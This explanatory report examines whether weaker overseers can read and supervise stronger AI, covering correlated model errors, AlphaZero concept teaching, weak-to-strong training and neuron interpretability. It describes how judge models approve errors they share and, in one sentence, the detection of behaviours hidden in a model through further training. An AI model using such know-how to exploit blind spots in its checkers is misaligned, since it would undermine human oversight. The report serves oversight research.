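The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. For example, CAPA between Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.04 for the original models and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar instruction data. They also found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident, which may help explain the result, since overconfidence would raise CAPA even if the models' choices had not become more alike.

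*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in other data, that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Errors were not necessarily independent even when the models came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

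### Why shared mistakes are weaker evidence

Goel and colleagues use models' mistakes as a stand-in for their internal workings, arguing that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. Inferring similar mechanisms from similar mistakes is less reliable, because two models with quite different representations can choose the same wrong answer if it is tempting or if both learned the same false claim. CAPA counts these cases as similarity because its expected agreement is calculated as if unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options.

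*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each question, it estimates from other models how often two wrong answers match, so a pair's shared wrong answer counts for little if other models also tend to choose it. This baseline would better test whether the trend with capability reflects something particular to each pair.

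Models can also have similar representations and reach different answers, as Usama and Chang found. The increase in shared mistakes is therefore compatible with converging representations but could happen without them.

### Using one model to check another

Shared mistakes weaken oversight, whatever their cause. If a model and its checker each get 10 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions. If half of the checker's errors fall on questions the model also gets wrong, that rises to 5 per cent, and the checker may approve all of those wrong answers.

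Goel and colleagues found this kind of leniency when nine language models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had answered 51 per cent of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly, compared with 41 per cent for the smaller Qwen model. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). A judge tends to approve errors that it would make itself because it has no answer key to check them against.

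Larger models also improved more when they learned from smaller models that made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained small models on a task, then used their answers to train larger ones. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy. Similarity varied more between tasks than between pairs of models, so features of the tasks may explain part of this correlation. Different mistakes alone did not ensure improvement, and Goel and colleagues excluded some small models that were less accurate than the larger ones because training on their answers made the larger models worse on some tasks.

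Adding more checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If 15 models each answered 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

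*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every careful forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A model closely related to another system may therefore recover more of what that system represents but be a poor choice for judging it, because it is also more likely to share the system's false beliefs. A developer could use one model to read the representations and a less similar one to judge what they contain, if the second model is capable enough to recognise the errors.

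## Can a weaker system learn a stronger system's concepts?

Moving vectors between models mostly transfers content that both already have. Teaching could achieve more, because a learner can acquire a concept it lacks. The best evidence from a superhuman system comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind trained entirely by having it play against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal vectors and taught them to a weaker version of the program and to four grandmasters.

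*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's vectors. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts the network had learned beyond these.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses both to explore many possible sequences of moves, called lines, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the line that looks best. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept can explain this choice. For example, a player's pieces may be more active throughout the chosen line than in a rejected line.

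They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's space. Let z_t⁺ be the network's vector after t moves of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ the vector after t moves of a rejected one. They look for a v that satisfies

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻  for every step t

Many vectors satisfy the inequality, and the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero. In practice, the inequality needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off after one or two moves add further inequalities and make it less likely that v reflects noise or a mixture of concepts.

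To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the standard chess rating system, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

The method produces a vector but doesn't describe what the vector means. To teach the concept to a learner, the researchers search for other positions where the same inequalities hold. They use these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's chosen line as the solution.

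### Teaching a weaker version of AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if another AI could learn it from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, they used the latest version that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the final AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

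After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the student did as well on unseen positions as versions of AlphaZero that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gave the range as 10,000 to 100,000. Some speed-up is unsurprising, because the student was given answers that self-play has to discover. A pass through a few positions is also much less work than an iteration of self-play, and the comparison measures performance only on positions for one concept, not overall strength.

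Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more on that concept than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more when tested on random positions. The concept's positions may therefore be better for teaching chess in general, and the students may have learned something besides the concept, or instead of it. The test scores only moves, so it can't show whether the students represent the concept as AlphaZero does.

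This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the cut to their rule for choosing a student, not to students that trained and failed, so the figure doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts a weaker system could learn. The remaining concepts are a small and unusual sample, which the researchers selected partly for being teachable, so success with them provides little evidence about the rest.

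The student was also an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design, which probably made learning easier. Subliminal learning, in which students learned from data such as lists of numbers, worked only between copies of the same model. AlphaZero's concepts were taught through meaningful examples, so they may transfer more widely, but testing a student with a different design and training history would provide better evidence.

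### Are the concepts new to people?

A concept that AlphaZero learned late in training may still be familiar to grandmasters. To check this, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They put the resulting vectors in two tables, one for each set of games, and compared the tables' ranks. A table's rank is the number of independent directions needed to represent all its rows. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544 respectively. The raw positions had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, so the difference is not explained by more varied arrangements of pieces in AlphaZero's games.

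The difference at layer 19, about 5 per cent, suggests that AlphaZero's games involve patterns that human games lack, but both sets of vectors come from AlphaZero's network. The rank for human games therefore describes how AlphaZero represents the positions that people reach. A grandmaster may understand an idea that never appears in these games, perhaps because opponents avoid it. Rank also counts every direction equally, whether the vectors vary along it a little or a lot.

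In a separate test, Schut and colleagues then tried to rebuild each concept's vector v from the k main directions in human games, and again from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability stage, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

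### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A random draw determined which puzzles came before the lesson and which after. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

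| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

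In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king more exposed, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

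The grandmasters already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised them, and one called it "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they consider relevant to a position. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, the grandmasters could build the new concepts with little effort from ones they already had. The barrier argument is about concepts that can't be built this way or would take too much effort to build, and this study may not have included any.

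Some of the improvement may have come from the players looking for stranger moves in general after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, rather than from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think grandmasters are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The experiment with AlphaZero's earlier versions had a comparison group that studied random positions, but the experiment with people had none. A comparison group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

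The statistics are also weaker than they appear. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, each a whole number of puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, results like these with an average of 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

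The AlphaZero study tested one game, where centuries of study have given people a rich set of concepts and a program can check every answer. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, so it would miss any that AlphaZero encodes in a more complicated way. It also explains each plan with one concept, although a plan may rely on several.

### When the weaker system is the teacher

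An overseer who can't learn everything a stronger system knows might still be able to direct it. Researchers study this possibility with weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researchers train a small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

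PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If a weak model is 60 per cent accurate, and a strong model reaches 70 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels but would have reached 80 per cent with correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap.

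A weak model doesn't need to read or understand a strong model's representations to provide useful training labels for it. The strong model already has the relevant concepts from its earlier training, and the labels indicate which ones to use. The main question is how much of what only the strong model can represent is lost by training it on the weak model's labels.

### What the strong model copies

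*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) answers this question with a formula for how much of a weak model's error a strong model learns from the weak model's labels. Suppose the strong model trains on n examples, whose correct labels form a list y of n numbers. For each model, a matrix (P_w for the weak model, P_s for the strong one) picks out the part of such a list that the model can learn from its representations. The weak model gets roughly P_w y right, and its error is the remainder, (I − P_w)y, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The strong model trains on labels that contain this error, but it learns only the part of the error that its own representations can express, P_s(I − P_w)y.

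Each P depends on the model's kernel K, the table of inner products between its vectors for all pairs of examples:

P = (K/n)(K/n + cI)⁻¹

The number c reflects how strongly training discourages complicated fits. If K/n has strength λ along a pattern of labels, P keeps a share λ/(λ + c) of that pattern. With c = 0.1, it keeps 90 per cent of a pattern with strength 0.9 but 9 per cent of one with strength 0.01. The kernel includes only the principal part of the representations, which is the set of directions that can be estimated reliably from n examples.

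The main theorem compares the strong model after training on weak labels with the same model after training on correct ones. Under certain conditions, the average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

P_s(I − P_w) therefore captures what the strong model can learn from its representations but the weak model can't learn from its own. When this quantity is larger, the strong model may fall further short of its potential, because the labels are wrong about things it could have learned correctly.

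Unlike CKA and mKNN, this quantity depends on which model is the stronger one. In the earlier example, model C lacked model A's distinction between dog and wolf, yet their CKA was 0.99. If we subtract the averages and ignore c, P_A(I − P_C) keeps that whole distinction, so its size is 1, while P_C(I − P_A) is zero because C represents nothing that A lacks.

Xue and colleagues give an example that can be solved exactly. The labels y have mean 0 and variance 1. The weak model's only useful feature is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is random noise and η is between 0 and 1. Its best prediction is ηy plus some noise, with an average squared error of 1 − η. The strong model represents y exactly but has no feature that tracks ζ. When it trains on the weak model's labels, the noise averages out and it learns to predict ηy. Its error is (1 − η)y, so its average squared error is (1 − η)².

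| η | Weak model's error | Strong model's error after weak labels | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 20% |

With correct labels, the strong model's error would be zero, so the share it recovers is always η. The benefit shrinks steadily as the weak model's representation gets worse, with no sudden cutoff.

The strong model improves on its teacher in this example because it doesn't share the teacher's noise. If its vectors also tracked ζ, it would reproduce the labels exactly, including the mistakes, and gain nothing. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's expected advantage over its teacher depends on how far their predictions differ. Goel and colleagues also observed that larger models improved more when they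 learned from smaller ones that made different mistakes. Similar representations may therefore help one system read another, but if the similarity extends to the weak system's errors, they may also make weak supervision less effective.

### How well the measure predicts results

The formula requires the correct labels y, which an overseer of a superhuman system might not have. Xue and colleagues therefore tested a simpler measure, the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can scale the length of a label vector. In each of three experiments, they kept the strong model fixed and varied the weak one.

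- To predict the properties of molecules, 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT, a larger model trained on chemical data. The small models differed in width and length of training.
- For judgements about justice and common-sense morality, 22 text-embedding models supervised NV-Embed-v2.
- For science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. This experiment retrained the whole strong model, which the theory doesn't cover.

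Across all eight datasets, the measure correlated strongly with the strong model's final error. It was also more reliable than model size. Some smaller molecule models were better supervisors than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer. Among language models with up to 8,000 numbers in their internal vectors, the measure still predicted the results well, even though vector length predicted them poorly.

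These results support using representations rather than parameter counts to measure the gap between two models. But the calculation has two adjustable settings, one for which directions count as principal and one for c, so the strength of the correlations may depend partly on the values chosen. Within each experiment, the strong model stayed fixed while the supervisor varied, so the results don't show what happens when the strong model improves and the supervisor stays the same.

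The theory suggests an answer for that case. Ignoring c, P_s(I − P_w) can only grow or stay the same if the strong model keeps all its old directions and gains new ones that the weak model lacks. The strong model may not perform any worse, but it will fall further short of its potential.

### Does a wider gap make this training less effective?

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested pairs of weak and strong models of different sizes. The method compares a weak model before and after training on people's preferences, and generates answers by favouring words that the training made more likely. The strong model then learns from those answers. When the strong model had 7 billion parameters, a supervisor with 7 billion improved it much more than one with 1.5 billion. Larger strong models also gained more. The improvement was greater when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised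 one with 7 billion than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised one with 3 billion.

When the strong model stayed the same size, a wider gap thus went with smaller gains, but the smaller supervisor probably also gave worse answers, which alone could explain the difference. The experiment with larger pairs shows that a stronger student can make better use of the teaching it receives. Neither comparison separates the effect of the capability gap from the effect of teaching quality.

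Weak supervision can also harm strong models. The same paper describes two strong models trained directly on answers from 3-billion-parameter models without the extra preference training. The table gives average win rates on two instruction-following tests.

| Strong model | Weak supervisor's score | Strong model before | After plain training | After the contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
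| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 21.8 | 26.5 | 14.1 | 41.6 |

Plain training lowered the Qwen model's performance almost to its supervisor's level and the Llama model's to well below its supervisor's. These strong models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had more existing skill to lose than a model learning a new task. The contrastive method used a better source, because its weak models had received the preference training. But direct training on answers from those improved models raised the strong models' scores by less than one point, so most of the contrastive method's gain came from the contrast.

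*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that a strong model learns poorly by imitating a weak one. It instead takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the strong model. This difference gives a direction of improvement that is largely independent of the models' size. Vitenko similarly found that a direction from a small model could change the habits of much larger ones. A weak system may therefore be able to indicate which way a strong one should change, even if it couldn't produce the improved behaviour itself.

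More teaching doesn't necessarily help the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student was much more capable. One likely reason is that a strong student with enough examples can learn the teacher's systematic mistakes as well as the task.

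### What this suggests about the location of a barrier

Of the three candidate locations for the barrier, this evidence best fits one that depends on the gap between the two systems. AlphaZero is far beyond human level at chess, yet the people closest to it in strength learned to apply some of its concepts. This counts against the strict form of a fixed barrier, in which concepts beyond human level are unreadable to everyone. A fixed barrier could still exist for other concepts, because Schut and colleagues selected theirs for being teachable and the players still failed on most of the final puzzles. The experiments provide little evidence about a barrier at middling capability, because none of them tracked how readable a system was as it passed through that range.

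The evidence for a barrier that depends on the capability gap is mostly indirect. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn the concepts, but they did not test weaker players. In the theory of weak-to-strong training, the loss grows with what the weak model can't represent, and in the example with η the increase is gradual. A barrier of this kind would make concepts steadily harder to learn as the gap widens, rather than impossible to learn beyond a certain point. But the language models in these experiments are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, so a sharper limit could still appear at wider gaps.

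Schut and colleagues' puzzles could test more directly whether the capability gap is the obstacle. Researchers could use them to teach the same AlphaZero concepts to club players, masters and grandmasters, and to versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Each group would also need lessons on human chess concepts it doesn't know, to account for weaker players learning more slowly in general. If the gap is the obstacle, weaker groups should fall further behind stronger ones on AlphaZero's concepts than on the human ones.

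## Are more capable models harder for people to interpret, and from what level?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero were trying to understand one program already far stronger than they were. Olah's curve covers models from very simple to superhuman, so testing it means measuring how well people can read models at several points along that range. Most measurements so far are of individual neurons. A neuron is a unit in a layer that outputs a single number, its activation, for each input.

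A large model could be harder to read than a small one because it contains more, because the available tools work less well on it, or because it uses concepts that people don't have. Researchers can spend more time reading the extra content and can replace poor tools, but even with plenty of time and perfect tools, they might not understand a concept that people don't have. Only this third cause would confirm the final fall in Olah's curve.

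### The dip at middling capability

Neel Nanda has pointed out that one-layer language models are easier to read than large ones. The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* defends the curve by suggesting that the large language models of the time were still inside the dip. GPT-2, for example, might have been too small to grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, and a larger model might have a single crisp concept for both. This defence is hard to refute, since anyone can place a hard-to-read model inside the dip. The post also concedes that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, so it is unclear where GPT-3 falls on the curve.

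One commenter had found a tiny network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock) very clean. The commenter guessed that symbols suit tidy algorithms, while image models use many parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Olah, who had listed overfitting and superposition among the possible causes of the dip, added that the two could work together. A feature that detects one memorised example is rarely active, so a network can pack it in with other features with little downside. An overfitted model would then be hard to read because of the packing, even if none of its features was confused.

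In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who worked with Olah on the early studies of InceptionV1, published an informal essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It describes retraining InceptionV1 with an improved design. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the improved network's were. The two networks had the same size and training data. The difference that Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 could therefore come from their designs rather than their capability.

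Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. In the smaller versions, one neuron might cover all cars, while in the larger ones different neurons detected different kinds of car. If Olah's original explanation were right, the small versions should have contained confused mixtures, but they had coarse concepts instead. This counts against the idea that limited capacity causes a dip in legibility, at least within this design. The evidence depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is legible, and the smallest version may still be well above the digit-recognition networks that Olah found hardest.

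Whether Nanda's observation holds also depends on which part of a model people try to read. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 Anthropic study, so even a simple model can have neurons that people can't interpret.

### How well people predict units in image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a large experiment with human readers. The experiment compared nine image classifiers with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. The smallest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

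Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each model. Workers recruited online saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit. Random guessing would be right half the time.

When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. Someone who recognised the pattern in 60 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest would get the same score. None of the other eight models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, although the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent. Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million did not make models easier to read overall, but it seemed to make the later layers easier to read and the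 earlier ones harder.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried artificial examples, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. People did worse with these, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models. The program may partly explain this, because researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each model but could not revisit every choice.

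These scores come from an easy test, in which the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply with real examples and almost to chance with artificial ones. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly but poorly understood how it responds to other images.

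Olah's curve predicts that models keep getting easier to read between InceptionV1 and human-level performance. In this experiment, they got neither easier nor harder to read with real examples. The experiment included no model as weak as AlexNet, so it can't settle whether the dip exists. It also covered only object recognition with ordinary objects, where foreign concepts seem least likely.

The result seems to conflict with Cammarata's claim that newer designs are more readable. But the workers made quick choices based on 18 images, while Cammarata studied neurons at length with newer tools.

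### GPT-4 as the reader

OpenAI replaced the human reader with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 received only this explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

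Explanation scores fell as the explained model got larger. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes them as plummeting. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. More capable explainer models raised the scores, but only slowly, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.

Concepts foreign to GPT-4 are an unlikely reason for the decline, because GPT-4 was more capable than the models it was explaining. The method itself had clear weaknesses. It allowed only a short explanation for each neuron, even if the neuron did several things, and it ignored how the neuron's output affected later parts of the network.

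OpenAI also searched for directions, each combining many neurons, that were easy to explain. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for these directions. The search selected for high scores, so it may have found the directions that were easiest to explain and missed the most important ones. Even so, the layer held content that GPT-4 could describe, although most of its neurons scored badly.

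### Reading neurons with newer tools

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI counted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. Cammarata recently re-examined the model with modern AI tools, and about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Better tools probably explain much of the difference, and a more lenient standard may explain the rest. Extra content or foreign concepts cannot explain it, because the model had not changed.

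The essay's best-known estimate is that about 90 per cent of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B is an open model from 2025 with 32 billion parameters. A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative, and each sign may mean something different. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

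The rise from 70 per cent in GPT-2 XL to 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B is weak evidence that larger models are easier to read. The first figure counts neurons and the second counts poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ. The models also differ in design and training. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, similarly warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like.

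The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. One neuron in InceptionV1 had puzzled researchers for years because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Almost any set of inputs fits a vague enough label. The V-shape label is specific enough to test, however, and the neuron does respond to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

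Goodfire tested labels more systematically in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model used them to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage as perfect predictions would have.

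Distinguishing text that activates a neuron from random text is an easy test, like the first one Zimmermann and colleagues gave their workers. Using text that nearly activates the neuron would make it harder. Repairing damage is better evidence, because the description has to capture something the model uses. Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions were most accurate for strong activations, which had most of the effect on the model's output. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

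Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron's effects can be more consistent than its triggers. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's triggers didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

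These readings have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through further training.

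These studies suggest that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, and that the low scores of 2023 were due more to the tools than to the models. They provide much less evidence about how readability changes with capability, because their detailed tests mostly cover single models.

### The amount there is to read

A reader who understands most neurons may still face far more of them in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. The method keeps the most active neurons, sets the rest to zero and checks how much the model's prediction error rises. The study compared 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, limiting the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token.

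| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size in all four families, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. The number of needed neurons still rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell, increasing 36-fold in Gemma 3. Someone who spent one second on each needed neuron would take about four hours to check a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than three days in the largest.

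Even if people could explain the same share of neurons in models of every size, a larger model would have more unexplained neurons. The middle of Cammarata's range for the share of poles not yet understood is 3 per cent. At that rate, the smallest Gemma model would have about 420 unexplained neurons per token and the largest about 8,600.

The neuron counts measure how much there is to read, not how hard each neuron is to understand. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Each neuron could therefore become easier to label even as the whole model takes longer to read. Splitting a general car neuron into several specific ones would not by itself explain the rise in neuron counts, since the model might need only one of them for a sentence about one kind of car. Larger models also have more layers,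 so each token passes through more neurons.

inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's sparsity figure generalises. Goodfire's model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Goodfire measured neurons in those experts and found that about 7.8 per cent were enough. Counting the neurons that run on every token raises the figure to about 18 per cent. In two other models of this kind, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons.

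### Models trained to be readable

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human concepts more cleanly. The result applies to models that the company trained for this purpose, and it sells models of this kind. Guide Labs labelled its training text with more than 33,000 human concepts and added a module just before the model's output. The module splits the model's internal vector h into three parts:

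h = k + u + ε

Here k holds the labelled concepts, u holds further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output step is linear, so each part's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly.

Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of computing power and measured four properties. These were how accurately the module detected the labelled concepts, how separate it kept the labelled and discovered ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the concepts' effects on the output matched their labels. All four improved with more computing power. To separate the effects of size and data, the company fitted each property m to

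m(P, D) = e ± (A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−β))

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is the value that the property approaches at large scale, and A and B set how far it starts from that value. The exponents α and β show how quickly parameters and data close the distance. This formula explained 62 to 94 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for computing power alone.

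Extra parameters mainly improved the detection and separation of concepts, while extra data mainly improved the match with human labels. Training takes roughly 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade one against the other. For example, a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about as much computing power to train as one with 2.4 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. The larger model should separate concepts better but match human labels less well.

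The study shows that greater size doesn't have to make a model harder to read if training rewards readability. It can't show what happens in ordinary models, whose training has no such reward. It also reveals little about foreign concepts, because people chose the labelled concepts in advance and any foreign ones would end up in u or ε. If the share of a prediction that passes through concepts includes the discovered ones, that share could rise even while people understood less of the prediction. It would be more informative to measure how much of each prediction depends on discovered concepts that people can't describe, and whether that amount grows with capability.

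### Comparisons with the human brain

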